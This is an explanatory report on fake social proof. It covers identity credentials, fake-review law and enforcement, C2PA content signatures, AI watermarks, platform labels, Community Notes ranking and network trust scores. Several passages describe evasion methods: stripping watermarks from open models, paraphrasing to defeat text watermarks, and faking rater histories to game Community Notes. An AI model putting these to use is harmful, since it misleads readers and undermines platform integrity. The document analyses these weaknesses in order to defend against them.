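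Government digital identity wallets could reach many more people. EU Regulation 2024/1183 requires every member state to offer one by the end of 2026. Citizens may choose whether to use the wallet, and the largest online platforms must accept it from users who want to log in with it. The wallet lets people prove single facts about themselves and use pseudonyms where the law does not require their names. But a pseudonym alone doesn't show that its holder has only one on that site, so a platform that wants one account per person would need a further guarantee. In Canada, British Columbia already issues a credential similar to the one Adler and colleagues propose.

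### Rented people and borrowed accounts

An operator who can't forge credentials may be able to rent them. Suppose people will lend theirs for $10. A thousand accounts on one site would then cost $10,000 in rent, far more than the $100 in the first example. But each credential also works on other sites, and to protect honest users' privacy, those sites cannot link its pseudonyms. The operator could therefore use each credential on twenty sites, which would cut the rent to 50 cents per account, and a ban on one site would not affect the other nineteen.

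Frequent checks would make renting harder, because the operator would need the lender's help each time. They would also annoy honest users, and Adler and colleagues expect some people to give up if the checks become too tiresome. How well credentials work therefore depends on what people charge to lend them. The Facebook recruits, all of whom would have passed a test of personhood, lent out their names for little more than a free product.

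People can also hand their verified accounts to an AI system. *Sam Altman's human verification company is now building for AI agents* (Snow, 2026) describes World's AgentKit, which lets verified people delegate their World ID to AI agents. Delegation has honest uses, such as letting an assistant book a table. A site can still limit fake crowds if it counts all the agents that act for one person as a single voice. But after someone signs up, the site may not be able to tell whether that person or an LLM is writing the posts, except through clues such as activity at every hour of the day.

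Verified people may all rely on a single source, as the bloggers did with Polar Bear Science. If a thousand of them ask the same AI assistant what to think of a new tax and post its answer, the site correctly counts a thousand humans, but readers learn little more than what the assistant said.

### Exclusion and surveillance

Requiring credentials can also exclude real people. About 850 million people have no official identity document, according to an estimate that Adler and colleagues cite, and refugees may find it especially hard to get or keep one. People can enroll biometrically without documents, but only if there is a machine nearby. Coinlive reports that World plans to focus on a limited number of dense cities, including San Francisco and New York, and to reduce its physical presence in regions it does not consider a priority.

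Making the credential optional helps only partly. Once most honest users have one, readers may reasonably start to distrust anyone who doesn't. A government could exploit this by denying credentials to dissidents, whose posts would then look like the work of bots.

The cryptography hides which credential a person is using, but websites can still recognize the person's browser or internet address. A dishonest site might also ask users to upload a passport, supposedly to renew their credential. The issuer could collect more data than it admits or issue false credentials for its own purposes. Adler and colleagues recommend outside audits and storing as little information as possible. They also mention that some governments have restricted World's data collection, in some cases temporarily.

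How much these risks matter depends on what a platform would otherwise require. A well-designed credential could reveal much less about users than a passport check would. On a site that now requires no verification, the same credential would add a barrier, which may be worthwhile for a public consultation but not for a forum about a rare illness.

### When the risk of punishment deters

The last term in the formula, the expected penalty, can outweigh the others. Suppose the campaign of 1,000 reviews on an open site costs $110 and would earn the seller $10,000. The expected penalty must exceed $9,890 to make the campaign unprofitable. With a fine of $53,088, the current US maximum for one violation, the chance of punishment would have to be about 19%. If each review counted as a separate violation, the maximum fine would be about $53 million, and a chance of one in 5,000 would be enough. But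 few small sellers could pay such a fine, and a regulator may not be able to reach a seller in another country.

The hotel study offers some evidence that the risk of exposure deters cheating. Hotels whose owners had several properties had fewer suspicious five-star reviews, and hotels near them had fewer suspicious negative ones. Mayzlin and colleagues argue that a fake review helps only one hotel, while getting caught can hurt every hotel the owner has. In one Irish case, TripAdvisor put a warning on a hotel after learning that an executive had solicited positive reviews, and removed reviews of other hotels in the same group. A company that can close and reopen under a new name risks much less by cheating.

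### What the law forbids

Several legal systems now ban fake reviews explicitly. Unlike laws on labeling AI content, these bans apply whether a person or an AI system wrote the review.

| Law | What it bans | What it asks of review sites | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: 16 CFR Part 465, in force since October 2024 | Creating, buying or selling fake reviews; paying for a particular opinion; trading in fake followers or views | Little, if they only host other people's reviews | $53,088 per violation |
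| UK: Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, in force since April 2025 | Submitting or commissioning fake reviews | Reasonable and proportionate steps to prevent and remove them | 10% of worldwide turnover |
| EU: Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, as amended in 2019 | Submitting or commissioning false reviews or endorsements | Reasonable checks before claiming that reviews come from real customers | At least 4% of turnover in some cross-border cases |

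The US rule is the most specific about fake counts. Everything-PR's *FTC Fake Review Rule* (2026) explains that the rule also treats a star rating without text as a review. It bans bought followers only when someone uses them for a commercial purpose, so it does not cover a crowd of personas arguing about an election.

Enforcement has been modest compared with these maximum fines. Before the rule existed, the FTC took action against Devumi, which had sold fake followers and views. The 2019 settlement imposed a $2.5 million judgment on its owner, most of which would be suspended once the owner paid $250,000. In December 2025, the FTC sent warning letters to ten companies about possible violations of the new rule. That month, it also canceled an earlier order against Rytr, an AI writing service it had accused of helping customers produce fake reviews. It said the original complaint had not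 met the legal requirements and the order unduly burdened AI innovation. People who post fake reviews remain liable, but the case suggests that US regulators will be reluctant to pursue the makers of general writing tools.

The UK places more responsibility on platforms, which can see far more than regulators. Even before the new fines took effect, Google promised the UK's competition authority that it would put warnings on the profiles of businesses that bought fake reviews. Amazon made similar promises in June 2025 and agreed to act against hijacked listings. Osborne wants Canada to demand tougher penalties from review sites and from social networks where sellers recruit reviewers. Many of the people involved are outside Canada, so the platforms may be the only part of the market that Canadian regulators can reach.

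Some fake social proof costs nothing to produce, so the only cost is the expected penalty. A shop can display any number it likes on its own website without creating accounts or writing text. The Online Citizen's *CCS flags three online retailers over fake urgency tactics* (2026) reports that Singapore's consumer watchdog acted against three online retailers in May 2026 for tactics that included fabricated visitor counts. All three stopped and promised not to use the tactics again.

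### The Singapore review seller

In September 2026, the same watchdog announced its largest fake review case so far. AsiaOne's *AI-generated reviews, paid Telegram reviewers* (2026) reports that one provider supplied fake reviews to about 100 businesses, including hair studios, restaurants and funeral services. The provider used generative AI to vary the reviews' style and add local details and small imperfections. Some reviews began with doubts before describing a good experience. Clients could edit the drafts and track their orders on a dashboard.

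The provider used AI to write the reviews but still recruited people on Telegram and paid them to post. This fits the formula, because AI had made the text cheap but the operation still needed accounts that looked real. Packages cost between $139 and $219, presumably in Singapore dollars. The provider also offered free replacements for reviews that platforms removed, up to 30% of the number ordered, so it bore the cost of removals up to that limit.

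The watchdog began with 47 of the businesses, and 45 of them admitted buying reviews. Those 45 promised to stop, to find and remove the fakes, and to improve their internal controls. They must also display an apology for six months on their websites, on social media and at their premises. Two businesses declined to make the required promises, and the watchdog is still investigating them. The provider admitted his part and must also publish an apology. AsiaOne's report does not mention any fines.

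For a local hair studio, six months of public apology may be a heavier penalty than a moderate fine, because its customers will see it. The apology matters less to a review seller, whose clients were looking for fakes. The expected penalty also depends on the chance of getting caught, which AI may reduce.

Two earlier Singapore cases came to light because the fakers had used real customers' identities. Global Compliance News (2024) describes a furniture retailer that posted five-star reviews with customers' initials and photographs of furniture in their homes, until some of those customers complained. CCCS's *Action Taken Against Lambency Detailing for AI-Generated Fake Reviews on Sgcarmart.com* (2025) describes a car-care business that used AI to write reviews under real customers' names. One customer reported a review she had not written. The people recruited on Telegram had little reason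 to complain, because they had agreed to post the reviews and were paid for it.

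## Recording and signing where content comes from

Purchases, deposits and credentials make fake voices more expensive. Genuine sources can also try to set themselves apart by publishing provenance, a record of who made a piece of content and how it has changed. Anyone can edit an ordinary record, so provenance systems protect theirs with digital signatures.

### How a digital signature works

A signer has two very large numbers called keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. To sign a file, software computes the file's hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one pixel, and combines it with the private key. Anyone can check the signature with the public key, but producing a valid one without the private key is practically impossible.

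This example uses small numbers to show the steps in RSA, a common signing method. Suppose the signer publishes 33 and 3 and keeps 7 secret, and the file's hash is 5. The signer raises 5 to the power of 7 and divides by 33. The remainder, 14, is the signature. To check it, a reader raises 14 to the power of 3 and divides by 33. The remainder is 5, which matches the hash. If someone edits the file and its hash becomes 6, the check fails. Anyone could work out the secret 7 from numbers this small, so real RSA keys have hundreds of digits.

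A reader also needs to know whose key it is. A company called a certificate authority checks the signer's identity and issues a certificate that links the public key to a name. Software that verifies signatures keeps a "trust list" of the authorities it accepts.

### One video from camera to screen

The leading standard for signing media comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose members include Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. The group calls its signed records Content Credentials. Suppose a hospital films a cardiologist explaining who should take a new drug.

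If the camera supports the standard, it creates a record with three parts (C2PA, 2025): assertions (such as the file's hash and a statement that the camera created the file), a claim that ties them together, and a signature. An outside service can add a timestamp to show that the file existed by a certain time. A valid record shows that the file came from a product with an accepted certificate and that nobody has since changed the parts the hash covers. It doesn't show that the cardiologist was in front of the lens. YouTube warns that someone could point such a camera at a screen showing synthetic content.

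The basic signature identifies a device or program, not a person. To add its own name, the hospital needs a separate identity assertion. C2PA's *Human and Organizational Identity Recommendation* refers users to another body, the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG), for this.

An editor then trims the video and adds captions. Editing software that supports the standard writes a new record that lists the changes and includes the original as a "parent ingredient", so viewers can trace the video back to the camera. Other software breaks this chain. The hospital can still sign the finished video, and C2PA argues that viewers can then rely on that signer despite the gap. This seems reasonable for an expert video, where the hospital's approval matters more than the make of camera.

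The record is most likely to disappear during upload. Platforms often resize and compress videos, so the file no longer matches the hash even if the picture looks the same. A platform or a faker can also delete the record, and C2PA does not prevent this. The hospital can prepare by storing a copy of the record online and adding an invisible watermark that leads software back to it. Software can also search for the record with a fingerprint, a code computed from the picture. Fingerprints can match similar pictures too, so C2PA recommends that a person check the result.

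Finally, the platform has to show the record to viewers. YouTube's "Captured with a camera" notice appears only in a video's expanded description, and only if nobody has edited the sound or picture, so the hospital's captioned version would probably not qualify.

### Weaknesses in the record

*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026), the first comprehensive independent security analysis of the standard, found that the standard did not achieve its own security goals. The basic cryptography was sound, but the rules for using it were not. For example, verification software doesn't have to check whether a certificate has been revoked. Nikon revoked a camera's certificate in November 2025, after a photographer had shown that the camera could sign an AI-made image. Months later, one approved tool still showed the signature as valid and another showed it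 as invalid, and neither showed that the certificate had been revoked.

The researchers also replaced timestamps without detection and changed the location in a Google Pixel photo without breaking its signature, because the signature did not cover that part of the file. Some records expired. An image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed verification in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file had not changed. C2PA says that adding a trusted timestamp before the certificate expires prevents this, but not every signer adds one. Golaszewski and colleagues advise against relying on the standard for journalism or legal evidence until its designers fix these problems.

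Apple released a rival system for photographs in September 2026. Apple (2026) explains that the iPhone 18 Pro's sensor signs the image immediately after capture, before the phone's other software can alter it. The phone also collects timestamps before and after the photo, which give a range for when it was taken. The system closes some gaps in C2PA, but developers quoted in InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) objected that a user could still photograph a screen.

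### Watermarks mark AI output

A signature lets a source vouch for its content, while a watermark usually identifies content as AI-generated. An AI developer builds the watermark into the system's output so that software can recognize it later. It may consist of tiny changes to pixels, sound or word choice. Finding a watermark is good evidence that AI made the content, but its absence is much weaker evidence that AI didn't, because someone may have removed it or used a model that doesn't add one.

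John Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed a watermark for LLM text in 2023. Before each word, a secret rule divides the vocabulary into two lists, and the LLM favors words on one of them. Suppose the lists are equally long and the watermark raises the share of favored words from 50% to 70%. A marked 30-word review would contain about 21 favored words, but roughly one unmarked review in 50 would contain at least that many by luck. A marked 750-word essay would contain about 525, a count that an unmarked essay would practically never reach by luck. Watermarks are therefore least reliable on the short texts that make up most reviews and comments. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a 2026 Microsoft report by Young, Vaughan and colleagues, adds that paraphrasing can defeat all text watermarks.

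Watermarks and signatures can also contradict each other. Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026), in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, produced images with a valid signed record of human authorship and a watermark identifying them as AI-made. Both checks passed because each was run independently of the other. Young and colleagues recommend linking the two, so that the watermark leads to the signed record. They also warn of attacks that make real content look synthetic, and suggest showing viewers where a picture was edited.

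### What platforms kept and showed in 2026

Platforms have become better at labeling AI content, but they still miss much of it. In an audit published in October 2025, Indicator posted 516 AI-made images and videos on five platforms, which correctly labeled 169 of them. It repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. The table shows Indicator's results and what a viewer could infer from a missing label if half of all images on the platform were AI-made and no real image had a label.

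| Platform | AI content labeled, March 2026 | Chance that an unlabeled image is AI-made |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn, Pinterest | 67% | 25% |
| YouTube | About 50% | 33% |
| TikTok | About 33% | 40% |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) | 46% |

On Instagram, a missing label would lower the chance that an image is AI-made from 50% to only 46%. Even the figures for LinkedIn and Pinterest are optimistic, because a faker can choose a tool that adds no mark.

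Some labels fail because companies use different formats. Meta marked its AI images with an older kind of metadata. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, reports that Instagram recognized some of these images but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. Platforms may also read a record without showing it. In a Washington Post test that the AI Incident Database reposted, no platform kept a video's Content Credentials or let users see them.

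YouTube has since begun to detect and label realistic AI videos automatically, and creators cannot remove the label if C2PA data confirms that AI made the video (The Next Web, *YouTube will now automatically label AI-generated videos*). TikTok joined C2PA's steering committee in July 2026 (The News International, *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling*, 2026).

Few publishers sign their pictures. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* found signed records in only 15 of 6,845 images sampled from websites by mid-2026, and four of those came from IPTC's own site. OpenAI was the most common signer, with six images, so a valid Content Credential doesn't mean a picture is a photograph.

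### What a valid signature leaves open

If the hospital's video reaches viewers with its signature intact, they can be fairly confident that the hospital approved it, but the cardiologist could still be wrong about the drug. C2PA itself says its records do not establish whether content is true.

The signature also doesn't show who wrote the words. According to CAWG's *Identity Assertion*, a named person's signature generally means they authorized the content or took part in producing it. A cardiologist could therefore sign a script written by ChatGPT or the drug's manufacturer. The record can list the prompt given to an AI system as an ingredient, but when a speaker reads a script aloud to an ordinary camera, the camera doesn't record where the script came from.

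Suppose ten clinics sign ten videos that praise the drug. Viewers can confirm that all ten signatures are valid, but the clinics may share an owner or have copied the same press release, so the videos could amount to little more than one independent source. Even proof of personhood would not rule this out. Apple's system makes independence harder to judge because it deliberately prevents outsiders from telling whether two photos came from the same phone. This protects photographers, but one person could present a set of genuine photos as the work of many witnesses.

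Signatures are not yet practical for most social proof. Young and colleagues note that text can carry secure metadata only in certain formats, such as PDFs and Office documents. A review or comment typed into a website usually can't carry it.

### Checking a doctor or a scholar

A signature also does not show that the signer is qualified. For doctors, a professional register can help. For example, anyone can search the UK General Medical Council's register by name to see whether a doctor may practice and is a registered specialist. But a faker can use a real doctor's name, as the makers of the videos impersonating doctors did. The register would need to confirm that the listed doctor controls the account or signing key, perhaps by issuing a digital credential after an identity check.

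According to the Content Authenticity Initiative, which Adobe founded, a trusted intermediary can attach professional accreditations and affiliations to a Content Credential. The initiative's free software can verify these records but cannot create them. No medical register seems to offer such a credential for public videos yet. YouTube has a simpler system. Since 2022, licensed American doctors and nurses have been able to apply for an information panel on their videos, but the panel is lost if someone copies the video to another site.

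Institutional signatures already work on a small scale. IPTC's *Sample Content from Verified News Publishers* shows signed material from the broadcasters WDR, CBC and the BBC, although one older CBC certificate no longer passes verification. SSL.com offers identity certificates to organizations and individuals (*CAWG Certificates*). A hospital could use one to vouch for its staff, and its signature would be better evidence than a badge anyone can buy, because vouching for an impostor could damage the hospital's reputation.

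For scholars, the nearest equivalent is ORCID, a free service that gives each researcher a permanent number and a public record. Anyone can open a record and claim a job at Harvard, but universities can also add jobs to researchers' records, and each entry shows who added it. Many journals ask authors to log in to ORCID instead of typing their number, which shows that the author controls the record. This already works in academic publishing, but readers have to notice whether the university or the researcher added an entry. A verified list of papers also doesn't show that the papers are sound, since a paper mill may have written them.

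### How readers respond to labels

Provenance labels can increase trust. Trattner, Forstner and colleagues (2026), in *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in Digital News Platforms Across Western Countries*, showed 6,114 people previews of news articles in the style of six outlets in the US, UK and Norway. People rated images as more credible, and trusted the news source more, when C2PA information accompanied the images. The results do not show that the labels helped people tell true stories from false ones. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026), a review, warns that viewers may mistake a credible record for proof that the content is true.

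Labels that identify AI text seem to do less. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. Some participants were told that an expert AI model wrote it, some that a human policy expert did, and the rest saw no label. The messages moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average. The labels did not significantly affect this change, how accurate people thought the message was, or whether they wanted to share it.

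Of the people who saw a label, 92.0% believed it, so they had not simply ignored the labels. That figure includes people who saw the false label naming a human expert. The other label called the AI an "expert", so a plain "AI-generated" label might have had more effect. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found, in a representative UK sample, that labeling an article as AI-generated made it seem less accurate but had little other effect.

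Wrong labels can harm honest writers. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues with human-written Airbnb profiles. Calling a profile AI-written lowered trust in its author, but only if readers thought they were seeing a mix of human and AI profiles. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) describes another experiment in which AI labels reduced trust even in true headlines, because readers assumed that AI had written the whole text.

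Putting warning labels on only some items also leads people to trust the unlabeled ones more, an "implied truth effect" that persists even when researchers explain the labeling policy. At Instagram's labeling rate, almost all of this extra trust would be misplaced. If signing becomes normal, people may instead distrust genuine content that lacks a signature. The World Privacy Forum notes that missing C2PA data can already count against content. That distrust would hurt people with good reasons to stay anonymous. Masnick (2026) relays a concern from the human rights group WITNESS that a filmmaker's software could add her identity to footage she wanted to leak.

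### Badges and account locations

Platforms also label accounts. Twitter originally gave its blue badge to prominent people and organizations after checking who they were. In 2019, Tavish Vaidya and colleagues reported two studies, with 748 and 2,041 participants, in which the badge had no significant effect on whether people would share or act on a tweet from an unfamiliar account. In 2022, the company began selling the badge for about $8 a month. The studies didn't test the paid badge, which is much weaker evidence of identity. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million, partly because it considered the badge's design deceptive.

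On most platforms, anyone can add "Dr." to their display name, and such a title may sway readers more than the old badge did. In *The Effect of Expertise Signaling when Sharing Medical Information in Opinion Dynamics* (2026), participants in 27 countries rated medical posts on X. They found posts more credible when the sender's display name included a professional title. A relevant profile and a link to scientific support made no significant difference.

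In November 2025, X began labeling each account with the country or region where it believes the account is based, regardless of what the account holder enters. *Location transparency reduces activity by accounts misrepresenting their location on X* (2026) found that accounts whose displayed location did not match the one they had claimed posted less afterward. The drop was 24.4% for accounts in Asia and 29.2% for those in Africa. The posts they still made received about as many replies and reposts as before.

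The labels therefore seem to have discouraged some of the people behind the accounts without making their remaining audience less responsive. Some of these people may have moved to new accounts with a consistent story, in which case deception fell less than posting did. The labels are also limited as evidence, because users can choose to show a broad region instead of a country, and someone who has moved abroad can look like an impostor.

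### What EU law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires some labeling. Companies that provide AI systems must tell people when they are dealing with an AI and add machine-readable marks to its output. Those who use the systems must disclose deepfakes, as well as AI-generated text on matters of public interest that no human has reviewed or taken editorial control of. *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations* (European Commission, 2026) gives exceptions for standard editing, such as correcting spelling, which should exempt many honest writers.

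These duties took effect on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, postponed other parts of the Act but kept that date for Article 50, according to the law firm Cobalt. It gave AI systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output, so the marking duty now covers old and new systems. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). A voluntary code of practice sets out how to comply and includes standard EU icons (Addleshaw Goddard, 2026).

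Masnick reports that the rules have already led Anthropic to watermark its models' writing, and objects that a simple AI mark doesn't distinguish people who need help with English from deceivers. Article 50 will be hard to enforce against hidden campaigns like those in Iran and China, because an operator who runs an open model can usually remove the software that adds the mark.

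## Scoring rules that give copies less weight

A site can learn something about each account from a signature or a credential, but it still has to combine the accounts' ratings into a score. Most sites add the ratings up or average them. Both methods give every account equal weight, so whoever controls the most accounts has the most influence on the score.

Suppose 60 residents vote against a new road and 40 vote for it. An operator with 21 accounts can reverse the result, for about $2 if accounts cost 10 cents each. If the site counted those accounts as one vote, the road would still lose by 60 to 41. A few extreme ratings usually move a median less than an average, but a median still gives every account equal weight, so anyone who controls more than half of the accounts can set it.

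Platforms use coordination detectors to find such accounts so they can remove them. A scoring rule can leave the accounts in place and reduce their combined weight, so a genuine user who is misclassified loses some influence rather than their account. To apply such a rule, the platform needs some sign of which accounts are independent.

### How bridging-based ranking works

Bridging-based ranking rewards approval from people who usually disagree. The best-known example is Community Notes, which X (then Twitter) began testing in 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Volunteers write notes that correct posts or add context. Others rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0), and X shows the note to everyone if it scores high enough. Meta has adopted the same algorithm.

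*Birdwatch* (2022) describes the original version, which predicts each rating as

predicted rating = μ + rater intercept + note intercept + rater factor × note factor

Here μ is the general level of ratings across the site, and the rater intercept measures how generous a particular rater is. The two factors place raters and notes on a single scale, which the software works out from past ratings. Nobody labels raters as left or right, but Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, report that the scale closely matches political ideology. The product of the factors is positive when a rater and a note are on the same side of the scale. The note intercept is the approval that remains after the formula accounts for generous raters and for raters on the note's side. X shows a note only if this intercept reaches about 0.40 and the note passes further checks.

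Suppose camp A has a factor of +1, camp B has a factor of −1, μ is 0.2, and all raters are equally generous. Everyone in camp A finds a note helpful and nobody in camp B does. If *i* is the note's intercept and *f* its factor, the ratings fit exactly when

1 = 0.2 + *i* + *f* and 0 = 0.2 + *i* − *f*

The solution is *i* = 0.3 and *f* = 0.5. The table compares this note with one that 80% of each camp finds helpful. Both notes have 90 raters from camp A and 10 from camp B.

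| | Average rating | Note factor | Note intercept | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only camp A approves | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | No |
| 80% of each camp approves | 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 | Yes |

The one-sided note has the higher average, but the factor term accounts for much of its support. Another thousand approvals from camp A would leave its intercept at 0.3.

If nobody from camp B rates the note, many combinations of *i* and *f* fit equally well. The real algorithm also penalizes large values, five times as heavily for intercepts as for factors, so it would assign about 0.13 to the intercept and 0.67 to the factor. A thousand accounts with the same voting history all have the same position on the scale, so they gain little from their number.

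The penalty also holds back notes with few ratings. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, calculates that it works like adding about nine ratings of zero. If a note with *k* ratings would get an intercept of *r* without the penalty, it gets about *r* × *k*/(*k* + 9) with it. The note that both camps like would score 0.32 after 10 ratings and reach 0.40 only after 18.

### Accurate notes that few readers see

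The notes that X shows seem to be mostly accurate. Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who work on the program at X's parent company, cite a 2024 study that found 97% of a sample of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines entirely accurate (*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, 2026). They also cite a finding that reposts fell by 46% after X attached a note.

However, X publishes only about 9% of notes, on average 26 hours after the post. By then, most people who will see the post have already seen it. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that a note attached within 12 hours cuts reposts by about half, while one attached after 48 hours cuts them by less than a tenth.

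Raters have rejected few of the unpublished notes, so the low publication rate doesn't show that most of them were bad. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that of 1.85 million notes written by January 2025, 88.1% were still waiting for more ratings and only 4.0% had the status "not helpful". Laprevotte looked at waiting notes that met every main condition except the intercept and found that about a third would have passed if they had kept receiving similar ratings.

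Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once its support is at least as strong, on each of several measures, as that of a few notes X has already published. In a replay of X's data, this rule added almost 36,000 notes. Randomly sampled raters liked them about as much as the notes that only X's rule published. For notes that both rules published, the proposed rule was faster by a median of only 0.9 hours.

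Coverage is especially poor on partisan subjects. In October 2026, the ratings company NewsGuard found that X had failed to flag 93.1% of the false claims it examined about the US midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes a rumor that officials had rigged the count in the Los Angeles mayoral election. The Associated Press, the state's governor and law enforcement all disputed it, and both people and AI systems wrote notes, but none of the notes got enough agreement to appear. If one camp rejects a true correction because the rumor suits it, the formula treats the correction as one-sided. A high intercept is evidence of agreement between camps, which is a useful but imperfect sign of truth.

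Agreement about a note can also break down after the note appears. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) found that 30.2% of displayed notes later lost their helpful status. Once a note was visible, people who usually agreed with its writer rated it up, and those who usually disagreed rated it down.

### How people manipulate the notes

Bridging makes it harder for a large group to publish a note just by outvoting others, but easier to block one, because strong opposition from one side can be enough. Indicator's *Inside a pro-Conservative influence operation on Community Notes* describes five accounts that worked together during the 2024 UK election to protect tweets by the Conservative Party and its candidates. They voted against 97% of the corrective notes on those tweets. Notes on 84 tweets disappeared at a higher rate than usual, though the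 accounts did not always succeed and some of their objections were fair.

Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran X's public code on simulated raters. When about 12% of them consistently marked down helpful notes, every note the system published was unhelpful. The code normally removes raters who often disagree with the final verdicts, but at this level the bad raters had changed those verdicts. X's data include about 1.5 million raters, so 12% would be about 180,000 accounts. The British case needed only five accounts, which makes it more worrying in practice.

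To fake agreement, an operator needs accounts that seem to belong to different camps. The formula infers a rater's camp from past votes, so the operator could give the accounts false histories of disagreement. Selvam and colleagues estimate that fewer than ten ratings from such accounts could have gotten up to 10.7% of notes with below-average scores published. They put the cost at about $30 per note, nearly all of it for phone-verified accounts.

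That estimate covers only the core formula, and X has other safeguards. It now compares a note's overall score with its score among raters X asked for an opinion, and can hold the note back if the two differ too much. If X asked 1% of raters, an operator would need a hundred times as many accounts, raising the cost to about $3,000. The hundredfold increase comes from the researchers' cost model, not from a test on the live site. Four of the researchers work on Community Notes.

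Some safeguards may pressure honest minorities. Since September 2022, new contributors have had to earn the right to write notes by giving ratings that match the final verdicts. Alimohammadi and colleagues found that the smaller camp's share of raters then fell from 41.6% to 36.2%. Among 1,202 people active before and after the change, the correlation between a rater's alignment with a note and their rating of it fell from 0.79 to 0.53.

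The researchers interpret this as minority raters conforming to protect their status. But the raters may have become less partisan, which is what X wants. Elon Musk's purchase of the company in October 2022 could also have changed how people rated. The researchers' alternative gives more weight to raters whose judgments are predictable after allowing for their usual views, so someone who consistently disagrees with the majority can keep their influence.

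### AI-written notes

X has let AI systems propose Community Notes since September 2025, but people still rate them. In the first seven months, raters approved 18.0% of AI notes for display and 8.9% of human ones, according to R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*. The AI and human notes were on different posts, so the higher approval rate doesn't show that AI writes better notes.

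Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer from November 2025 to January 2026 and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Raters on the left, in the center and on the right all rated the AI notes higher on average, by about 10 percentage points among centrists and by less on the right. Yet X displayed 13% of the AI notes, compared with 18% of the human notes, because AI writers could see a post only after enough users had flagged it, which left less time to collect ratings.

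X owns the largest AI writer, which wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those displayed in June 2026, according to Miller and colleagues. DiResta (2026), in *Briefing*, reports that the share of displayed notes had reached 55% by September, all from six accounts. X's models therefore now write most of the displayed corrections in a program that was meant to give users that power.

Six writers who post many notes don't create a false impression of broad agreement the way six thousand raters would, because notes don't count as votes. But if one company's models write most notes, the same mistakes and blind spots will tend to recur. X also trains one of these models on notes that people found helpful in the past. This could make its notes accurate and well sourced, or merely make them sound neutral to both camps, and ratings alone can't fully distinguish the two.

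AI has helped more with the supply of notes than with the shortage of raters. The number of notes displayed each day rose by 86% in about a year, but 88% of all notes are still waiting for ratings.

### Trust that flows through a network

Bridging uses voting patterns to estimate how independent people are. Network trust scores use social links instead, on the theory that an operator can create any number of accounts but can't easily get real people to befriend them.

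*Aiding the detection of fake accounts in large scale social online services* (Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues, 2012) introduced one such method, SybilRank. The site first gives some trust to accounts it knows are genuine. In each round, every account divides its trust equally among its friends. The process stops after a few rounds, before much trust has reached groups of fakes. The site then divides each account's trust by its number of friends, so that accounts don't rank higher just for having more friends. Finally, it inspects the accounts with the lowest scores.

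Suppose 10,000 genuine users have 50 friends each, which makes 500,000 links if each friendship is counted from both sides. Genuine users also accept 100 friend requests from an operator's fakes. Once trust has spread evenly among the genuine users, about 1/5,000 of it passes to the fakes in each round. After 13 rounds, the fakes hold at most 0.26% of all trust, whether there are a thousand of them or a million, because links among the fakes only redistribute the trust they already hold.

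At Tuenti, a Spanish social network, about 90% of the 200,000 accounts that SybilRank ranked as most suspicious deserved suspension, compared with 5% of those that staff inspected after user reports. These figures don't show how many fakes it missed, and the method was designed to find fakes, not to weigh opinions. *Systems Applications of Social Networks* (2017) describes a related approach to voting, in which each vote needs its own path through the network. If each link can carry only one vote, a thousand fakes behind 100 links can cast at most 100 votes.

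Both methods rely on genuine people rarely linking to fakes. AI personas that chat about football for months could befriend many real people. If the fakes in the example had 10,000 links to genuine users instead of 100, they could collect up to 23% of the trust. The problem is older than LLMs. *Social Turing Tests* describes fakes that befriended enough genuine users to make most automated detection ineffective.

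Later methods adapted to this. *Integro* predicts which genuine users are likely to accept fake friends, and gives their links less weight. At Tuenti, it ranked accounts significantly better than SybilRank did. *Friend or Faux* (2020), by Facebook researchers, uses differences in how people respond to friend requests from fake and real users. But a fake persona that behaves like a pleasant stranger may get the same responses as a real user.

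Trust scores can also penalize genuine newcomers, and communities with few links to the accounts the site started from. Starting from known genuine accounts in many communities reduces this problem. On sites where people follow strangers, a follow is weaker evidence than a friendship, because few people check who they follow.

### Discounts for people who vote together

Correlation discounts give less weight to people who often make the same choices. The idea is well developed in quadratic funding, a way of sharing out money that Vitalik Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl proposed in 2018. A central fund tops up small donations so that each project receives

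(√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + … + √*c*ₙ)²

where *c*₁ to *c*ₙ are the individual donations. One person who gives $100 gets the project $100, but 100 people who give $1 each get it $10,000. The formula deliberately rewards broad support, so it also rewards one person who splits $100 among 100 accounts and collects $9,900 from the fund.

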